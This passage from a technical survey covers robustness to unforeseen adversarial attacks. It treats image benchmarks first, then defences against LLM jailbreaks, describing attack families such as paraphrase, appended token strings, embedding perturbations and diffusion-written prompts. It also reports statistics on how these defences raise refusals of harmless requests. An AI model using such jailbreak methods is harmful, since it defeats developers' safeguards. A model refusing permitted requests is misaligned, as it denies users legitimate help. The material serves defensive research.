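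Claim 3 can fail badly for a classifier that is far from linear. An earlier section described a version of the artificial task, with budgets of 1.5η for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1, in which a nonlinear classifier withstands each attack on at least 65% of examples. A mixed attack defeats every classifier there:

1. The attacker spends a third of the ℓ1 budget, which is 1, to move the strong feature from 1 or −1 to 0.
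2. The attacker spends the other two-thirds on ℓ∞ changes of size η, which move the mean of every weak feature to 0.
3. Examples with either label now have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance.

None of the five training rules compared earlier would prepare a model for these mixtures, because even MSD always produces a perturbation inside one of the norm balls. Where rotations are possible, developers should at least include mixtures in their tests.

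### ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench

Perceptual training and the method in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) are two of several defences aimed at unseen attacks. Such defences were hard to compare without a standard test, so Kang and colleagues built one called ImageNet-UA. Its later version, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, has 19 attacks, none of which limits pixel changes by a norm.

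Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that draws something on the image x according to a list of hidden settings δ. In the wood attack, for example, the function overlays rings like those in a tree trunk, and δ shifts the points used to calculate them. The attacker runs PGD on δ within a budget, using gradients through both the classifier and the drawing function. PGD can therefore optimise every attack, from snowflakes to coloured polygons.

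Eight of the attacks form the main test. They are the wood attack, the snow, Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks described earlier, and three others:

- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each.
- **Pixel** lowers the resolution block by block.

Developers are not allowed to train on these eight attacks, but they can use the other 11 to tune a defence. The defence's score, UA2, is its average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. Kang and colleagues ran a study to check that people could still recognise the images at that strength.

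The last column below gives the lowest accuracy under any of the eight attacks, which is an upper limit on union accuracy.

| Network | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
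| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | No adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

CutMix is an ordinary augmentation method that pastes part of one training image into another. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images, has the highest UA2 in the table even though it had no adversarial training. Resistance to ℓ∞ attacks is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a good UA2. Among the ResNet-50s, the ℓ2-trained model scores almost 4 points higher than the ℓ∞-trained one but does worse under ℓ∞ attacks.

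The models differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one training method. It shows that large models can be vulnerable to very different attacks. DINOv2 had 46.2% accuracy under the kaleidoscope attack and 14.3% under the JPEG attack, while the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt had 2.5% and 39.0%, respectively.

UA2 averages over these differences, so it suits a randomly chosen attacker who does not adapt to the model. Against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image, none of these models could classify more than 14.2% of the images correctly.

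The earlier version of ImageNet-UA also shows that a training budget can be too large. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored them against six other attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. As explained earlier, each score is relative to training on that attack itself. Budgets are in brightness steps.

| Training attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
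|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 | 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2 | 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 steps improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the score on unseen attacks by almost 5 and clean accuracy by more than 9. A developer who tuned the budget on ℓ∞ attacks alone would choose the worse model for unseen attacks. With ℓ2 training, the score on unseen attacks drops only at the largest budget, and then very slightly. The ℓ2 model with a budget of 1,200 has about the same ℓ∞ score as the ℓ∞ model with a budget of 4, but it does better on unseen attacks.

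Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on ℓ2 adversarial training by adding more attacks, whereas multi-norm training clearly helped in Croce and Hein's test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different datasets and budgets, and Croce and Hein's best methods all trained on ℓ1, which Kang and colleagues used only for testing.

MultiRobustBench, the leaderboard from Dai and colleagues, can score a defence against a known set of attacks or against unforeseen ones. All 16 published CIFAR-10 models on it did worse against their worst attack than random guessing, which is right one time in ten. A model can do worse than chance because the attacker steers it away from the right answer.

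### Simulating unknown attacks during training

*Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, by Lei Zhang and colleagues, tries to make robustness to new attacks part of the training objective. Like MNG-AC, Meta Invariance Defense (MID) takes a temporary step, but it measures the result on an attack it did not use for that step.

MID starts from a pool of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD and two are versions of MIM, a similar attack whose steps build up momentum. One version of each aims for a particular wrong class and the other for any error. Every round of training then goes as follows:

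1. Draw three of the four attacks and compute the model's loss on images altered by them.
2. Take one temporary training step to reduce this loss.
3. Compute the temporary model's loss under the fourth attack, which plays the part of an unknown one.
4. Return to the original weights and update them to reduce the sum of both losses.

Let J₁ be the loss on the three attacks, J₂ the loss on the fourth, g₁ and g₂ their gradients with respect to the weights, and α the size of the temporary step. For a small step, the sum is approximately:

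**J₁ + J₂ − α × (g₁ · g₂)**

The last term favors weights for which the two gradients point the same way, so that training against the three attacks also helps against the fourth. The noise generator in MNG-AC is meant to produce a similar alignment, but between noisy images and attacked ones.

The loss itself comes from a teacher network, which Zhang and colleagues train on clean images and then freeze. The teacher has an encoder that turns images into features, a classifier that labels the features and a decoder that turns features back into images. MID trains only a new encoder, the student, using three penalties:

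- The student's features for an attacked image should match the teacher's features for the clean one.
- If the decoder turns the student's features into an image, the teacher's features for that image should also match those for the clean one.
- The teacher's classifier should give the right label when it receives the student's features.

The finished model consists of the student encoder and the teacher's classifier.

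Zhang and colleagues report higher average accuracy for MID than for adversarial training on every dataset they tested. MID averaged 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 63.6% on ImageNet, while adversarial training averaged 54.3% and 55.0%. These averages include clean images and the attacks used in training.

One reason to distrust the comparison is that two of the five "unknown" attacks in the main results are close relatives of PGD. FGSM is a single gradient-sign step, and BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. Both are new algorithms for a type of attack the model had already been trained on. The Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels, are better tests of transfer.

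The scores also look wrong. On CIFAR-10, MID had 64.5% accuracy on clean images but 69.9% under untargeted PGD, although a working attack should never raise accuracy. A single gradient-sign step cut accuracy to 41.6%, even though it is a weaker attack than PGD.

The stated default budget is 0.3, almost ten times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. If this were an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker could change every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 to the same mid-grey, and hardly any classifier could keep the reported 53.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

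A likely explanation is that many of the attacks did not target the finished model. Zhang and colleagues write that they attacked the target model directly, but they also write that the teacher generated the attacks, which stayed fixed during testing. Images made to fool one network are usually much less effective against another.

The results therefore don't show whether holding out an attack during training helps. A better test would use a pool of different attack types, such as ℓ1 changes, rotations and snow, and attack the finished model directly with types outside the pool. It would also include a SAT model trained on the same pool, to separate the effect of the simulated unknown attack from the effect of training on more attacks.

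## Mixing attack types when training language models

Chatbot developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get an answer by rewording the request or adding text to it. Researchers call a prompt that gets past the refusal a jailbreak. Each way of altering the request is an attack type, and training against one type often leaves the model open to others, much as it does with image classifiers.

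The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A second language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

### Changing the text or its representation

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training can alter the prompt before or after this conversion.

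Discrete attacks change the text of a request. Some paraphrase it, some have another language model revise it repeatedly, and some use gradients to choose a string of tokens to append. Searching through possible texts is slow because the attack has to swap whole tokens and can't move gradually between them. Training Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, against appended strings took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

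Continuous attacks add a small δ to the embeddings, usually within an ℓ2 limit, so PGD works as it does on images. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes this as orders of magnitude more efficient than discrete attacks. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden layers instead, also for efficiency. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that written attack prompts can never be exhaustive.

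The altered embeddings generally match no real tokens, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why this still helps. It proves a bound on the error of a simplified model that solves regression problems while its original input is under attack. The bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

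Continuous training doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. None of its six continuous set-ups gave a better balance of security and usefulness than training on fixed text attacks. In one set-up, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten cut the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the score on a mathematics test fell from 83.0% to 69.7%.

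### How MixAT combines the two

*MixAT* (2025), by Csaba Dékány and colleagues, applies continuous changes to prompts that already contain discrete ones. The set of allowed changes is:

**{x′ + δ, where x′ is a paraphrase of x and the ℓ2 norm of δ is at most 0.075}**

Here x′ stands for the embeddings of the paraphrase. Training on each batch of harmful requests goes as follows:

1. With probability ½, replace the requests with paraphrases that use one of 40 persuasion strategies. Otherwise, keep them as they are.
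2. Run ten steps of a continuous attack on the embeddings to make a harmful reply more likely.
3. Update the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. A further term rewards good replies to ordinary prompts.

With P for the probability that the model gives to a reply, the loss is the average of:

**log P(harmful reply | attacked prompt) − log P(refusal | attacked prompt) − log P(good reply | ordinary prompt)**

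Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with DualAT, which trains on either a paraphrase or a continuous change in each batch, never on both together. DualAT more closely resembles SAT, while MixAT is more like training on the mixed attacks that Tramèr and Boneh used only for testing.

### Counting whether any attack succeeds

Their main score is the "at least one" attack success rate (ALO-ASR), the percentage of harmful requests for which any attack in the set gets a harmful answer. It therefore equals 100% minus union accuracy.

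The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr-7B, and the "at least one" column also covers attacks not shown. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the XSTest test set that the model answered.

| Training | Paraphrase | Revision by another model | Appended string | Human-written | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
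|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Continuous changes only | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Appended strings only | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
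| MixAT with appended strings | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Models trained on one kind of text attack resist that kind well but fail against others. The model trained on appended strings withstood every appended-string attack, but paraphrases succeeded against it on 65.0% of requests.

MixAT's lead over DualAT in this table is only three requests out of 40, which could be chance. Varying the share of paraphrased batches from 10% to 90% gives a stronger comparison. MixAT did better at eight of the nine settings, with an average "at least one" rate of 13.9% against DualAT's 37.8%. Paraphrasing just 10% of the batches gave MixAT a rate of 22.5%, compared with 75.0% for the same training schedule without paraphrases.

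The results on other models vary more.

| Model | At least one: no defence | Continuous only | Paraphrases only | MixAT | Harmless requests answered: no defence, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 98.0%, 40.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 94.4%, 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 52.5% | 99.2%, 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 99.2%, 40.4% |
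| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 98.8%, 47.2% |

MixAT has the lowest rate on every model, but the paper's headline figure of under 20% does not hold for Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B.

The small test set also makes the scores imprecise. On Zephyr-7B, five of the attacks, none of which used appended strings, never succeeded against MixAT on the 40 requests. When 240 requests were used, at least one of the five succeeded on 6.7% of them. The scores also vary because the attacks are partly random. In three rounds of attacks on the same continuously trained model, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. An attacker who kept the prompts from all three rounds would succeed on at least 70%.

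### The cost in compute and usefulness

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT took four hours on two GPUs and cost about $11, compared with nearly seven hours and $20 for continuous adversarial training alone. MixAT was cheaper only because it used 300 updates instead of 760, even though each update took about 50% longer. Including appended strings in a tenth of the training raised the cost on a newer GPU from about $11 to $80.

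MixAT also depends on generating attacks against the current model throughout training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all attacks in advance against the original model, the "at least one" rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B.

The loss of usefulness depends on the test. Zephyr-7B's score fell only from 56.2% to 55.8% on multiple-choice questions, but from 61.4% to 54.3% on open-ended conversation. Llama3-8B's conversation score fell from 73.3% to 55.6%.

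The largest drawback of MixAT is that models refuse more harmless requests. Llama3-8B answered 98% of harmless requests that looked suspicious before MixAT and 40% afterwards. Zephyr-7B answered 74% after MixAT, but three training runs with different random seeds gave 63%, 74% and 88%. It therefore takes several training runs to tell whether one method leads to fewer refusals than another.

### Giving hard examples more weight

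Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which changes only how training averages the losses. It resembles the min-max weighting for images, but it weights individual examples instead of attack types:

**weight of an example ∝ exp(its loss / T)**

A small T puts most of the weight on the hardest examples. With losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 and T = 1, the weights are 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. WARDEN adjusts T during training.

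Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Llama3-8B cut the success rate of appended strings from 12.5% to 5.0%, or from five successful requests to two. WARDEN helped more where the original method was weak. On Mistral-7B, adding it to one form of continuous training lowered the average success rate over four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. But when one version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama3-8B, the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions, compared with 100% after the same training without WARDEN. The paper does not report the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. Giving hard examples more weight also does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks, according to the paper.

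### Attack families left out of training

MixAT trains mainly on paraphrases and continuous changes, so most of the text attacks used to test it were already new to the model. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) gave it a harder test. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a given passage, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful reply. They also proposed distributional adversarial training (DAT), which applies continuous changes to such prompts.

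The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests for Llama3-8B.

| Training | Appended string | Revision by another model | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous changes only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with appended strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
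| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

One new attack family raised MixAT's "at least one" rate to 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. The number of attempts doesn't explain the result, because random edits also had about 1,000 tries per request and almost never succeeded against MixAT.

DAT trained on diffusion prompts, so its 36% is a result on a type of attack it had already seen. The other attacks in the table were new to it, but continuous training alone resists them about as well. Training only on diffusion prompts also produced a model with narrow robustness, which random edits defeated on 88% of requests.

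The choice of training prompts also mattered. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 diffusion prompts per request and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. The first withstood 78% of diffusion attacks and the second 39%, when both were about equally willing to answer harmless requests. The model learned much less from easy examples, as with random noise on images.

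In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer with a different kind of defence. They keep the model's weights fixed and learn to strengthen or weaken the output of some attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. They trained on 60 harmful prompts from three families and 60 harmless prompts, then tested on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine families, six of which were not in the training set.

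| Model | Harmful prompts rejected: before, after | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 87.5%, 99.4% | 7.6%, 14.0% |
| DeepSeek | 61.7%, 98.5% | 18.0%, 22.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2%, 97.4% | 4.0%, 7.6% |
| Vicuna | 77.8%, 100.0% | 10.8%, 14.8% |

These averages include the three familiar families. The attacks also seem fairly weak, since they succeeded on only 12.5% of prompts against the undefended Llama-3.1, while attacks on an undefended Llama3.1-8B in the MixAT tests succeeded 69% of the time on average.

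*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) also reports good transfer. Its defence trains on combinations of two or three known attack methods, and four unseen methods each succeeded less than 10% of the time on Qwen and Llama models. But MixAT had also generalised well to several new attacks before the diffusion prompts broke it, so success against a few held-out attack families is weak evidence of robustness to other new ones.

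### What carries over from images

Image and language models trained against one attack type fail against others. The stricter score counts an input as a failure if any attack succeeds, so it includes failures that an average hides. For the continuously trained Zephyr-7B, the most successful single attack worked on 55.0% of requests, but at least one attack worked on 67.5%. Different attacks succeed on different requests, just as the eight unseen attacks in the image tests succeeded on different images.

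The norm ball has no good equivalent for text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that an image attack has to preserve what the picture shows, because if it turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Limiting the size of the change roughly ensures this. A chatbot should never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on how far an attacker may change the prompt.

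Researchers could still agree on a limit on attacks for comparing methods. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes counting only attack prompts that pass a fluency test, set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, and reporting the computation each attack uses. This would make results easier to compare, but real attackers don't have to write fluently.

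Without an agreed budget, developers also cannot use single-attack models as a ceiling, as they can for images. Nor can they rely on the check that an unlimited attack always succeeds. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited automatic attacks on language models often fail where people succeed. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, so the "at least one" rate is best read as a lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

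### Noise generators for language models

No published study appears to have used a meta-learned noise generator to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The nearest methods each lack part of the idea:

- *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds noise to hidden layers during safety training, but the noise is random.
- *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) trains a noise generator for models that combine images and text, but it rewards noise that fools the model, as Rusak and colleagues' image method does.
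- *Steering Beyond the Support*, from 2026, simulates the internal activity of a jailbroken model without using any known attack, and trains a defence on the result.

A generator like the one in MNG-AC could add noise to the embeddings, where gradients are available. Its temporary training step would need second-order derivatives through a model with billions of weights, which would probably take a lot of compute.
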